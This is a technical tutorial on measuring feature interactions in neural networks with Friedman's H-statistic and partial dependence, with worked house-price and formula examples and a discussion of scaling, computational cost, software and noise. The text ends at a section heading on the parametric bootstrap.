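# Auditing a neural network for feature interactions with Friedman's H-statistic and tree ensembles

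## What a feature interaction is and what the audit asks

A neural network turns a list of input values, its features, into an output such as a price or a probability. Two features interact in the network when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. To look for interactions, an auditor chooses inputs and records the outputs, without needing to read the network's weights. Friedman's H-statistic measures how much of the variation in a model's output comes from features acting jointly rather than separately. Tree ensembles, models that combine many decision trees, can imitate the network in a form where joint effects are easier to find. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) illustrates why someone would look for interactions with the example of doctors who want to compare those in a risk model with those already described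 in the medical literature.

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* gives an example in which a model predicts house prices from size and location. The model predicts 150,000 for a small house in a bad location, 250,000 for a big house in a bad location, 200,000 for a small house in a good location and 400,000 for a big house in a good location. Extra size therefore adds 100,000 in a bad location and 200,000 in a good one, so no single number describes the effect of size. If the prediction for the big house in a good location were 300,000, size would add 100,000 in both locations, and each prediction would be the sum of a base price, a size effect and a location effect. The actual prediction is 100,000 higher, and this extra 100,000 is the interaction. It equals the difference between the two size effects, (400,000 − 200,000) − (250,000 − 150,000).

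An interaction is a property of the function that maps inputs to outputs, so it doesn't depend on whether big houses tend to stand in good locations. That tendency is a correlation between the inputs. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008) warn in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* that some authors call such a correlation an "interaction". Correlation does make interactions harder to measure.

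### Interaction, main effect and order

The H-statistic comes from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, and so does the definition that goes with it. A function $F(x)$ has an interaction between numeric features $x_j$ and $x_k$ if

$$E\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2 F(x)}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}\right)^2\right] > 0.$$

The inner derivative is the rate at which the effect of $x_j$ changes as $x_k$ changes. Squaring it before averaging stops positive and negative values from cancelling. For categorical features, a difference of differences, like the one for the houses, replaces the derivative. If $x_j$ and $x_k$ do not interact, the function can be written as $F(x) = f_{\setminus j}(x) + f_{\setminus k}(x)$, where the first term does not depend on $x_j$ and the second does not depend on $x_k$. The house prices cannot be written this way, because any sum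 of that form has a difference of differences equal to zero.

The same idea extends to larger groups. Three features have a three-way interaction if the function cannot be written as a sum of three functions, each leaving out a different one of the features. For smooth functions, this again means that the mixed derivative, now with respect to all three features, is nonzero somewhere. The order of an interaction is the number of features involved.

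A second route to the same notions breaks the whole function into pieces:

$$F(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots$$

Here $f_0$ is a constant. Each $f_j$ is a main effect, the part of the output that depends on one feature alone. Each $f_{jk}$ is a pure two-way interaction, the part of two features' joint effect that remains after their main effects are removed. Higher-order terms continue up to one containing every feature. This is called the functional ANOVA decomposition. The pieces are unique only under an added condition. For independent inputs, the usual condition is that every piece except the constant averages to zero over each of its own features. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) connects the two approaches by stating that two features interact exactly when some nonzero piece, of any order, contains both.

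Some models limit the order of interactions by design. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes neural additive models, which sum separate functions of chosen feature subsets. If every subset has one feature, the model has only main effects. An ordinary network has no such limit. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and about a million subsets in all, and the features in any of these subsets may interact.

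Tsang and colleagues use the function $x_1x_2 + \sin(x_2+x_3+x_4)$ to show that one function can contain interactions of different orders. The mixed derivative in $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1, so those two interact. The mixed derivative in $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ is $-\cos(x_2+x_3+x_4)$, which is not zero everywhere, so those three have a three-way interaction. Any derivative that combines $x_1$ with $x_3$ or $x_4$ is zero. The function thus has one pairwise interaction that is not part of a larger one, {1, 2}, and one three-way interaction, {2, 3, 4}.

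Under this definition, the pairs inside {2, 3, 4} must interact too. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ did not interact, the function would be a sum of one part without $x_2$ and another without $x_3$. Every part would then leave out at least one of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, so there could be no three-way interaction. Sorokina and colleagues, who credit this observation to Giles Hooker, use it to save work by testing a triple only after finding that all three of its pairs interact. The converse is false, since their example $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3$ has every pairwise interaction but no three-way one.

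A measurement that averages over other features can miss an interaction. In the function $x_1x_2x_3$, with each feature independently −1 or 1 with equal chance, $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact by the definition. But their joint effect has one sign when $x_3$ is 1 and the opposite sign when $x_3$ is −1, so it averages to zero over $x_3$ and the pure two-way piece $f_{12}$ vanishes.

### Partial dependence

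The H-statistic is such a measurement. It rests on partial dependence, the model's average output when chosen features are fixed and the rest take their values from the data. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced it as a way to plot what a model does. For a set $S$ of chosen features, with all the others written $\setminus S$,

$$F_S(x_S) = E\left[F(x_S, X_{\setminus S})\right], \qquad \hat F_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_S, x_{i,\setminus S}).$$

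The right-hand formula is the estimate from a dataset of $N$ rows. The auditor sets the chosen features to the same values in every row, leaves the other features unchanged, runs the model on each row and averages the $N$ outputs.

The dataset here is the four houses. To get the partial dependence on size at "big", we set all four houses to big, keep their locations, and average the model's predictions. The predictions are 400, 400, 250 and 250 (in thousands), with a mean of 325. At "small" they are 200, 200, 150 and 150, with a mean of 175. The same steps for location give 300 for good and 200 for bad. Subtracting the overall mean of 250 leaves main effects of ±75 for size and ±50 for location.

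| Location | Size | Prediction | Main effect of size | Main effect of location | Mean plus main effects | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | big | 400 | +75 | +50 | 375 | +25 |
| good | small | 200 | −75 | +50 | 225 | −25 |
| bad | big | 250 | +75 | −50 | 275 | −25 |
| bad | small | 150 | −75 | −50 | 125 | +25 |

The last column is the pure interaction. Its entries are smaller than the 100,000 found earlier because the decomposition spreads the surplus over all four houses, but their difference of differences is still 100. The H-statistic compares this kind of remainder with the total variation.

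Main effects depend on the data as well as the model. If three of the four houses were in good locations, the partial dependence on size would be 362.5 for big houses and 187.5 for small ones, a gap of 175 instead of 150, even though the model had not changed. The difference of differences would still be 100.

Fixing a feature at a chosen value in every row also breaks its link with the other inputs, and this is deliberate. *Greedy Function Approximation* explains that averaging only over rows in which the feature really has that value would mix the model's dependence on the feature with effects that come only from its association with other features. Partial dependence avoids this mixture and recovers an additive term exactly, up to a constant. Because the link is broken, however, some queries may describe cases that never occur.

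### Trees, ensembles and networks as functions

Partial dependence can be computed for any function that returns a number, so it applies to both trees and networks. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature ("is the location good?", then "is the house big?"), and every path through the questions ends in a leaf that holds a fixed number. A tree ensemble adds up or averages many trees, $F(x) = a_0 + \sum_m a_m f_m(x)$. A random forest averages large trees, each trained on its own random sample of the data. Gradient boosting adds up trees that are usually small, each trained to correct part of the error left by the earlier ones. A feedforward network works in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function, very often $\max(0, z)$, called ReLU. The output is a weighted sum of the last layer's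 values. Without the nonlinear function, the whole network would reduce to a weighted sum of the features, which has no interactions.

The derivative test works poorly for both trees and ReLU networks. A tree's output is flat between jumps, and a ReLU network's output is made of flat or tilted planes, so the mixed derivative is zero almost everywhere even when features interact. For example, the single unit $\max(0, x_1+x_2)$ returns 2, 0, 0 and 0 at the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The difference of differences is 2, which reveals the interaction. For these models, the audit should use the definition by sums and check it with finite differences.

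Whether two features interact can also depend on the scale of the output. A classifier usually computes log-odds and then converts them nonlinearly into a probability. Suppose two features each add 2 to log-odds that start at −4. The features don't interact on the log-odds scale. The probabilities, however, are about 0.02 with neither feature, 0.12 with only one and 0.50 with both. Their difference of differences is 0.28, so the features do interact on the probability scale. Both results are correct, so the auditor has to state the scale before reporting either one.

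### Three objects an auditor can confuse

A report that "age and dose interact" could describe the true relation between inputs and outcomes, the network under audit, or a second model trained on the same data. In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) define one partial dependence for the true function and another for the trained model. They show that the two differ because of the learner's systematic error and chance in the training sample. They also define a version averaged over many retrained models, which describes the training procedure more than any one network.

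Friedman and Popescu point out that even a very accurate model can contain interactions that the true relation lacks, especially when inputs are strongly correlated. They call these interactions spurious and try to suppress them, because they want to learn about the world. An auditor wants to learn about the network itself. If the network will be used to decide about loans or treatments, the auditor should treat a spurious interaction as a finding, perhaps the most important one.

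An H-statistic computed on the network's outputs describes the network. If it is computed on boosted trees trained on the original labels, it describes only those trees, because equally accurate models can rely on different interactions. Trees trained on the network's outputs describe the network only as far as they reproduce it. Sorokina and colleagues test whether two features interact in the process that generated the data, by preventing a model from combining them and checking whether its predictions on fresh data get worse.

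Experimental results can also make these levels hard to tell apart. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) ran the same measurements on known formulas and on models fitted to noisy data from them. The H-statistic ranked the truly interacting pairs first on the formulas and on random forests, but its precision fell to 0.15 on neural networks. This could mean that the networks had learned other interactions or that the statistic was inaccurate on them. But another index, built on Shapley values (which divide a prediction among features), ranked the true pairs first on the same networks, so the networks had evidently learned those pairs and the low precision was mostly due to the statistic. A likely reason is that the H-statistic is a ratio, so a pair with almost no effect can still score high.

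How to treat correlated inputs also depends on whether the aim is to explain the model or the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of crediting single features, one that breaks the correlations among inputs and one that keeps them. For a model of loan default, breaking the correlations worked better: when applicants changed the features it ranked highest, the predicted risk fell much further. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, keeping the correlations identified more of those 40 genes. An audit of a network resembles the loan case because it aims to explain the model, so partial dependence is suitable, since it also breaks the correlations.

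### One input or the whole dataset

The H-statistic is a global measure of how much features interact over a dataset, whereas an applicant whom the network has refused has a local question, about a single input. Global and local results can differ sharply. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses the model $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, where $x_2$ is −1 or 1 with equal chance. The partial dependence on $x_1$ is flat because the effect of $x_1$ is positive in half the cases and negative in the other half. But for an input with $x_1 = 1.5$, the product term contributes 4.5 or −4.5, depending on $x_2$.

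Oh measures the local interaction of two features by comparing the input with a reference row. The measure is the output for the input, minus the output with the first feature replaced by its value in the reference row, minus the output with the second replaced, plus the output with both replaced. For the big house in a good location, with the small house in a bad one as reference, this is 400 − 250 − 200 + 150 = 100. The average over all four houses as references is 25, which is the remainder in the table. The same pair of features can have a positive interaction for one input and a negative one for another. In a model of medical insurance charges, for example, Oh found that the interaction part of smoking's effect changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

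A local value also doesn't show how the features combine. Take two features spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model that returns 1 if either is above 0.5. When both are high, either one is enough for an output of 1, and their pairwise Shapley interaction is −0.25. If the model instead requires both to be high and only one is, the low feature keeps the output at 0 whatever the other's value, and the interaction is again −0.25.

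## Computing the H-statistic on a network

Friedman and Popescu developed the H-statistic for models built from decision rules, but they note that the same strategy works for any black box that returns predictions. The auditor chooses an output, a set of features and a set of reference rows, computes partial dependences over those rows, and compares the joint partial dependences with the separate ones.

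### Choosing the output, the features and the rows

The output has to be a single number, so if a network predicts several quantities or class probabilities, the auditor computes a separate set of statistics for each. The network should also always return the same output for the same input. Many networks use dropout, which switches off random units during training. If dropout stays on during the audit, random variation between calls will look like interaction.

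Several input columns may encode one feature. Suppose three columns stand for "house", "flat" and "bungalow", with a 1 in one column and a 0 in the others. The auditor should replace all three together, because changing them one at a time could describe a dwelling that is both a house and a flat. Changing a feature's units does not affect H, because the network receives the same cases either way.

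The reference rows supply both the values the auditor fixes and the values the auditor averages over. They should come from the population on which the network will be used, because a different population can give a different H for the same network.

### The pairwise statistic

If features $x_j$ and $x_k$ do not interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of their separate ones, $\hat F_{jk} = \hat F_j + \hat F_k$, once each function has a mean of zero. The pairwise H-statistic measures how far a model departs from this equality:

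$$H_{jk}^2=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat F_{jk}^{(i)}-\hat F_j^{(i)}-\hat F_k^{(i)}\right]^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat F_{jk}^{(i)}\right]^2}$$

The index $i$ runs over the $N$ reference rows. The term $\hat F_{jk}^{(i)}$ is the joint partial dependence at row $i$'s values of the two features, and $\hat F_j^{(i)}$ and $\hat F_k^{(i)}$ are the separate partial dependences at those values. The auditor centres each function by subtracting its mean over the $N$ rows. The numerator sums the squared differences between the joint effect and the sum of the two separate effects, and the denominator sums the squares of the joint effect.

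The house prices from the previous section show why centring matters. For a big house in a good location, the joint partial dependence is 400 (in thousands), and the separate ones are 325 for size and 300 for location. Subtracting them directly gives 400 − 325 − 300 = −225, which is meaningless because it removes the average price twice. Subtracting the mean of 250 from each number first gives 150 − 75 − 50 = 25, the remainder found earlier. The four squared remainders add up to 2,500 and the four squared joint effects to 35,000, so H² is 2,500/35,000, or about 0.07. The interaction accounts for about 7% of the variation in the joint effect of size and location.

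The formula uses the combinations of values that occur in the data, so common cases count for more than rare ones. A partial dependence plot uses a fixed grid instead (Mayer, 2025, *Interaction Statistics*).

A second example has a larger interaction. Let $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, where each input is independently −1 or 1 with equal chance. The partial dependence on $x_1$ is $x_1$, because $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ both average to zero when $x_1$ is fixed. Likewise, the partial dependence on $x_2$ is $x_2$.

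| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Joint partial dependence | Separate, $x_1$ | Separate, $x_2$ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The squared remainders sum to 4 and the squared joint effects sum to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so H² = 1/3. The interaction is one of the function's three terms, which all have equal variance.

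The same function also shows how much H² depends on the rows used to compute it. If $x_2$ equals 1 in 90% of the rows instead of half, H² drops from 1/3 to 1/11. The product $x_1x_2$ then equals $x_1$ in most rows, so the main effect of $x_1$ accounts for most of its variance.

Some publications report H² and others its square root, H. In this example, H² is 0.33 and H is 0.58. A reported value of 0.2 means that interaction makes up 20% of the joint effect's variation if the value is H², but 4% if the value is H.

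### One feature against all the others

Friedman and Popescu's other main statistic measures whether a feature interacts with anything at all. It compares the network's full output with the sum of two partial dependences, one on $x_j$ alone and one on all the other features together:

$$H_{j}^2=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[F^{(i)}-\hat F_j^{(i)}-\hat F_{\setminus j}^{(i)}\right]^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[F^{(i)}\right]^2}$$

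Here $F^{(i)}$ is the network's output for row $i$ minus the network's mean output. To get $\hat F_{\setminus j}^{(i)}$, the auditor keeps every other feature as it is in row $i$, gives feature $j$ its value from each of the $N$ rows in turn, averages the outputs and centres the result. The denominator, the total variation of the network's output, is the same for every feature, so the auditor can rank features by $H_j^2$.

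For independent inputs, the pairwise numerator contains only the pure two-way term $f_{jk}$ of the functional ANOVA decomposition, while the one-against-all numerator contains every term, of any order, that combines $x_j$ with at least one other feature.

The denominators differ too. If we add a third input to the example, so that $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 + 3x_3$, the pairwise H² for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is still 1/3, because their joint effect hasn't changed. But the output's variance is now 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12, so $H_1^2$ is 1/12.

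One-against-all H can also detect interactions that no pairwise H detects. For the function $x_1x_2x_3$ with the same ±1 inputs, each pair's joint partial dependence is zero, so pairwise H is 0/0. The partial dependences $\hat F_1$ and $\hat F_{\setminus 1}$ are also zero, but the output is not, so $H_1^2 = 1$. A high one-against-all value without any high pairwise value suggests an interaction of three or more features, for which Friedman and Popescu define another version of H.

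Auditors usually begin with one-against-all values and then look at pairs. *Feature Interaction* does this for a random forest that predicts the sex of penguins from body measurements. Body mass had the highest one-against-all value, and the pairwise values showed that it interacted mostly with bill depth and species. The one-against-all values differed when computed separately for each species, especially for body mass.

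Mayer's package also computes a single number for the whole model, the share of the output's variation that remains after subtracting all the main effects. This is a sensible place to start because, if the share is tiny, no interaction has much influence on the output over the chosen rows, even if some pairwise values are high.

### The scale of the output

The classifier in the previous section has log-odds of $-4 + 2a + 2b$, where the features $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. Suppose its owner approves a case when the predicted probability is at least 0.5.

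| $a$ | $b$ | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.119 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.119 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 |

If $a$ and $b$ are independent and each equals 1 with probability 0.5, the same network has an H² of 0 for its log-odds, 0.14 for its output probability and 0.33 for its decision.

*Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, 2021) computes H on the log-odds scale when there are two classes, while *Feature Interaction* uses predicted probabilities in its penguin example. Log-odds suit an auditor who wants to know how the network combines its inputs before converting the result to a probability, but probabilities are better for finding out how the features jointly change the number that a doctor or lender will read.

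Regression models can have the same issue. Mayer gives the example of a model whose log prediction is additive in the features. It has no interactions on the log scale but has them everywhere on the original scale, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying effects.

For more than two classes, Inglis and colleagues replace the log-odds with

$$g_k(x)=\log p_k(x)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K}\log p_m(x),$$

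where $p_k(x)$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Most classification networks compute a raw score for each class, exponentiate the scores and divide by their sum. For such a network, $g_k$ equals the raw score of class $k$ minus the average raw score. An auditor who sees only the probabilities can thus recover the scores up to a shared constant, unless the interface has rounded some probabilities to 0.

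### High scores from small denominators

Pairwise H² measures interaction as a share of a pair's joint effect, so it can be high even when that effect is negligible. For example, let $f = 10x_3 + 0.01x_1x_2$, again with independent inputs of −1 or 1. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ has a main effect, so their joint partial dependence, $0.01x_1x_2$, is all interaction. The numerator therefore equals the denominator, and H² = 1. Yet changing $x_1$ or $x_2$ moves the output by only 0.02, compared with 20 for $x_3$.

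Trained models often contain such pairs, because a model rarely ignores an irrelevant feature completely. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, ran into the problem on a standard test formula known as the Friedman benchmark:

$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5 + \text{noise}.$$

The data contain ten independent features, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, and $x_6$ to $x_{10}$ have no effect. For gradient-boosted trees fitted to such data, H ranked the pairs ($x_8$, $x_9$) and ($x_7$, $x_{10}$) highest instead of ($x_1$, $x_2$).

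The formula helps explain this result. Most of the joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is main effects, since the sine term tends to rise as either feature rises. Integrating gives an H² of only about 0.16 for the true pair. A pair of irrelevant features will rank above it whenever interaction makes up more than about 16% of their tiny joint effect, which can easily happen because such features have no real main effects.

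Greenwell and colleagues propose another measure. They fix one feature, compute the standard deviation of the joint partial dependence as the other feature varies, and measure how much this standard deviation changes with the fixed value. They then swap the two features' roles, repeat the calculation, and average the two results. This measure ranked the true pair first on the boosted trees and on a network with eight hidden units, though they did not report H for the network. But it can also miss an interaction. For $x_1x_2$ with inputs of ±1, the effect of $x_1$ has the same size and opposite signs at the two values of $x_2$, so the standard deviation doesn't change and the measure is zero, whereas H² is 1.

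Inglis and colleagues keep H but drop its denominator. Their unscaled H is the square root of the average squared remainder:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat F_{jk}^{(i)}-\hat F_j^{(i)}-\hat F_k^{(i)}\right]^2}$$

It has the units of the network's output, so for the houses it is 25,000. *Feature Interaction* gives a version without the $1/N$, which grows with the number of rows and is about 22 times as large for 500 rows. Auditors should therefore check which version their software uses.

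Inglis and colleagues compared the two forms of H on a random forest fitted to 1,000 rows from the Friedman benchmark. Both forms identified the true pair. The scaled form also gave high values to many pairs of irrelevant features, and most of these disappeared with the unscaled form. Irrelevant pairs also scored high in Greenwell and colleagues' boosted trees, but there the true pair was hard to find, so the harm from the denominator depends on the model. Even without the denominator, Inglis and colleagues found a false interaction between two strongly correlated features.

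Friedman and Popescu had already proposed a remedy, dividing the pairwise numerator by the total variation of the output, as in the one-against-all formula. They kept the original denominator for analysts who want to detect an interaction even when it has little influence on the output. The table compares the three choices.

| Function and pair | Pairwise H² | Unscaled H | Share of the output's total variance |
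|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, pair (1, 2) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| $10x_3 + 0.01x_1x_2$, pair (1, 2) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Friedman benchmark without noise, pair (1, 2) | 0.16 | 1.34 | 0.07 |

The share of total variance always ranks pairs in the same order as unscaled H, because every pair is divided by the same total. The choice between them is a matter of units. For a lender, unscaled H measures an interaction in percentage points of predicted risk, while the share allows comparisons between networks with different outputs. Pairwise H² is still useful for describing a pair that matters, because it shows whether the two features act mainly together or mainly separately.

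An unexpected pair may be an interaction the network learned rather than a measurement error. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) measured interactions on the Friedman benchmark with finite differences, which do not involve H's denominator. The true pair accounted for 30.95% of the total interaction strength in an ordinary network and 60.66% in a network with units that multiply their inputs. The true pair was about equally strong in both, so the ordinary network had learned more interactions that the benchmark's formula lacks. These interactions are real properties of that network, and an audit should report them at their actual size. They may help explain why Oh found H so imprecise on neural networks.

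### The number of network calls

With $N$ rows of data, computing each partial dependence function takes up to $N$ network calls at each of $N$ points, or $N^2$ in all. For 10 features, there are 10 single-feature functions and 45 pairwise functions. With 500 rows, each of these 55 functions takes up to 250,000 calls, so the total is up to 13.75 million.

The one-against-all statistics need no further calls. Computing $\hat F_j$ for a feature $j$ already fills an $N \times N$ table, in which the entry in row $i$ and column $l$ is the network's output when feature $j$ comes from data row $i$ and all other features come from data row $l$. Averaging along a row of the table gives $\hat F_j$, averaging down a column gives $\hat F_{\setminus j}$, and the diagonal holds the network's ordinary predictions. *Feature Interaction* gives a worst case of $3N^2$ calls for a one-against-all statistic,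 but sharing the table reduces this to $N^2$.

The time needed for 13.75 million calls depends on the network. A small network that handles a million inputs per second needs about 14 seconds. A large one behind an interface that answers 100 queries per second would need about 38 hours, and its owner might charge for each query. Features with few distinct values require fewer calls. A pair of yes-or-no features has four combinations, so its joint partial dependence takes 2,000 calls instead of 250,000.

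The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. For 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and the full calculation takes about 1.26 billion calls. The documentation of Mayer's R package *hstats* recommends computing $H_j^2$ for every feature, keeping the features with the highest values (roughly the square root of the total number), and examining pairs only among those. Keeping 10 of the 100 features leaves 45 pairs and reduces the total to about 36 million calls.

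Friedman and Popescu instead suggest leaving out features that have little importance in the model. This can exclude interacting features if the importance measure does not account for interactions, because two features may matter only in combination. For independent inputs, selecting features by the one-against-all statistic $H_j^2$ is safer. A strong pairwise interaction raises $H_j^2$ for both features, so this method can miss the pair only if enough other features have higher values.

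Using 50 rows instead of 500 saves even more, cutting the computation for each partial dependence function to a hundredth. But each function is then an average over only 50 outputs, so its random error is about three times as large.

This error does harm when the network has higher-order interactions. A purely additive network scores zero with any sample of rows, because averaging over the other features only adds a constant, which centring removes. In $x_1x_2x_3$, however, the joint partial dependence on $x_1$ and $x_2$ is zero only because $x_3$ averages to zero. In a random sample of 30 rows, the average of $x_3$ is typically about 0.18 away from zero, which leaves an estimated joint effect of about $\pm0.18x_1x_2$. With 500 rows, the distance is typically 0.045. Adding rows therefore shrinks the unscaled H but not the scaled H², because the denominator of H² shrinks too.

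Inglis and colleagues used very small samples. For boosted trees that predict cervical cancer from 14 features, they computed the H-statistic for all pairs on 30 random rows in about 16 seconds. A random forest with 17 features took about 79 seconds on only 20 rows. In the cancer model, the number of sexually transmitted diseases and the number of sexual partners appeared to interact strongly, although each had low importance. But the plot of their joint partial dependence was flat and showed no sign of an interaction. Inglis and colleagues don't identify the cause, but with only 30 rows, the high H-statistic could easily be due to chance.

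*Feature Interaction* advises repeating the calculation a few times to see whether the results are stable. An auditor can compute unscaled H on several random samples of rows and increase the sample size until the highest-ranked pairs keep the same order across samples. A stable H-statistic can still be small, and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* notes that there are no established thresholds for calling one strong, moderate or weak. A stable result could also be due to chance in the training of the network. Checking for this requires a comparison with values computed when no interaction is present.

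### Software

The *hstats* package (version 1.2.2, October 2025) works with any model that has a prediction function, including a network. By default it draws 500 random rows, computes $H_j^2$ for all features, and computes pairwise statistics among the five features with the highest values. It reports scaled H² by default, and setting both "normalize" and "squared" to false gives unscaled H. An auditor will usually want to change both settings because the default pairwise statistic uses the troublesome denominator.

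The package can also replace each continuous feature's values with 50 representative ones. For a single feature, this cuts the points from 500 to 50 and the computation tenfold. It saves little for pairs, because 50 values of each feature can form up to 2,500 combinations, more than the 500 that occur in the rows.

Its documentation includes an example with about 14,000 house sales in Miami. Mayer fitted boosted trees to the logarithm of the price, using six features, and the interaction statistics took two seconds to compute on a laptop. Main effects left 10% of the variation in predictions unexplained. Distance to the ocean and the age of the house interacted strongly, and plots showed that age had a weaker effect on price near the ocean. The plots are necessary because H measures the strength of an interaction but not its direction or shape.

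Other R packages include iml, which *Feature Interaction* uses, and vivid, which Inglis and colleagues use to show unscaled H and feature importance in one heatmap. The packages gbm and pre compute H only for particular kinds of models, so they can't be used directly on a network. For Python, *Feature Interaction* points to PiML.

### A recent application to a neural network

In *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning*, Charbonneau, Deck and Schneider (2026) applied pairwise H to a network that predicts how quickly snow's albedo (its reflectivity) changes. The network has 331 weights and four inputs: the current albedo, the air temperature, the rate of snowfall and the cosine of the sun's angle from the vertical. They trained it on about 87,000 daily records from 40 sites in the United States. With only four inputs, they could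 report H for all six pairs. The table gives these values and their squares.

| Pair of inputs | H | H² |
|---|---|---|
| Sun angle and temperature | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| Snowfall and sun angle | 0.13 | 0.017 |
| Snowfall and temperature | 0.12 | 0.014 |
| Snowfall and albedo | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| Albedo and sun angle | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| Albedo and temperature | 0.04 | 0.002 |

Charbonneau and colleagues conclude that the pairwise interactions are weak and the network is mostly additive, so they concentrate on plots of single features. They also report that the values stayed stable when they changed how they grouped the data and when they allowed for correlations among the inputs.

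H² is a share of the variance of each pair's joint partial dependence, not of the network's prediction as the paper describes it. The error matters little here because, for independent inputs, a pair's joint effect cannot vary more than the whole output, so the pair's interaction would be an even smaller share of the prediction's variance.

Albedo and temperature have the lowest H in the table, at 0.04. This is the most surprising value, because Charbonneau and colleagues built the network to multiply the two features before passing the product to later layers. Including a product in a network's design lets it combine two features, but the trained weights may give the product little influence or offset it elsewhere. An auditor who had only read the design might have expected this pair to have the strongest interaction.

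Six pairwise values are not enough to conclude that the network is mostly additive, because interactions of three or four inputs can average out of every pair, as in $x_1x_2x_3$. One-against-all statistics for the four inputs would detect these interactions and, with 500 rows, would require a million calls to the network. Charbonneau and colleagues state that their scheme processes millions of inputs per second, so the check would take about a second.

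## Telling a real interaction from chance

Two features that do not interact in a network have an H-statistic of zero. But Gao and Sun (2026) explain in *Beyond Interaction Scores* that a fitted model has some interaction between nearly every two features, even when the data contain none, because it also fits the random noise in its training data. An auditor therefore needs to know which values of H to expect when the features do not interact in the data.

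### Why no fixed threshold works

*Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) explains that H has no established thresholds because its distribution is unknown. A small calculation shows why no single threshold would work.

Suppose size and location each affect house prices but do not interact. A model predicts the price of each of the four kinds of house by averaging 25 past sales of that kind. Individual prices, in thousands, have a standard deviation of 50 around the true average, so each prediction has a standard error of 50/√25 = 10. These errors don't cancel exactly, so the model has an interaction that doesn't exist in the market, with an unscaled H of about 5. If the main effects are ±75 for size and ±50 for location, as before, H² is about 0.003.

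Suppose the model instead groups the sales by two irrelevant features, such as whether the house number is odd and whether the seller's surname has an odd number of letters. Unscaled H is again about 5, but the two main effects are now noise of the same size as the interaction, so H² averages 1/3.

The real interaction in the original house prices has an H² of only 0.07. A threshold of 0.1 would exclude it, yet the irrelevant pair would exceed that threshold about 68% of the time if the errors are normally distributed. More data would not help, because with 100 times as many sales the irrelevant pair's unscaled H falls from 5 to 0.5 but its H² still averages 1/3.

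Unscaled H avoids this problem. When Gao and Sun dropped the denominator in tests on boosted trees, the share of true pairs that ranked in the top 15 rose from 48% to 88%. Even so, no single threshold for unscaled H works in every case, because the value that noise produces depends on the number of training rows, the amount of noise and the training method.

### Sampling error and learned noise

Chance can affect an H-statistic in two ways. Sampling error arises when the auditor computes H on a fixed network from a limited set of rows. Learned noise is an interaction that the network picked up from chance patterns in its training data.

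More queries reduce sampling error without retraining. Sampling error pushes H upwards on average because the formula squares the remainders. An auditor can avoid this bias by computing the remainders at the same points from two separate samples of rows and multiplying the two sets, instead of squaring one. In the earlier example of $x_1x_2x_3$ with 30 rows, the square of the estimated interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ averages 1/30. The product of two independent estimates is positive as often as negative and averages zero, the correct value.

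If a network has learned an interaction from noise in its training data, extra queries can't remove it, because the interaction is part of the network. A network trained on different data would probably have learned a different interaction.

Only sampling error matters when auditing what this network does. If a few unlucky borrowers in the training data led a credit network to refuse young applicants with two credit cards, the audit should report that interaction whether or not the pattern holds among borrowers in general. Learned noise matters when asking whether the interaction exists in the world or whether a retrained network would still have it.

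For a fixed network, the auditor can choose a threshold based on its practical consequences, such as one percentage point of predicted risk, and check that unscaled H stays above it across samples of rows. An ordinary significance test is a poor substitute. In SAILS, Heiß and colleagues run such tests on changes in a model's output but treat the p-values as a rule of thumb, because the tests assume that each value contains independent random error and a fixed model's outputs contain none. An auditor can also generate as many queries as the budget allows, and with enough of them even a negligible interaction would look statistically significant.

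### The parametric bootstrap

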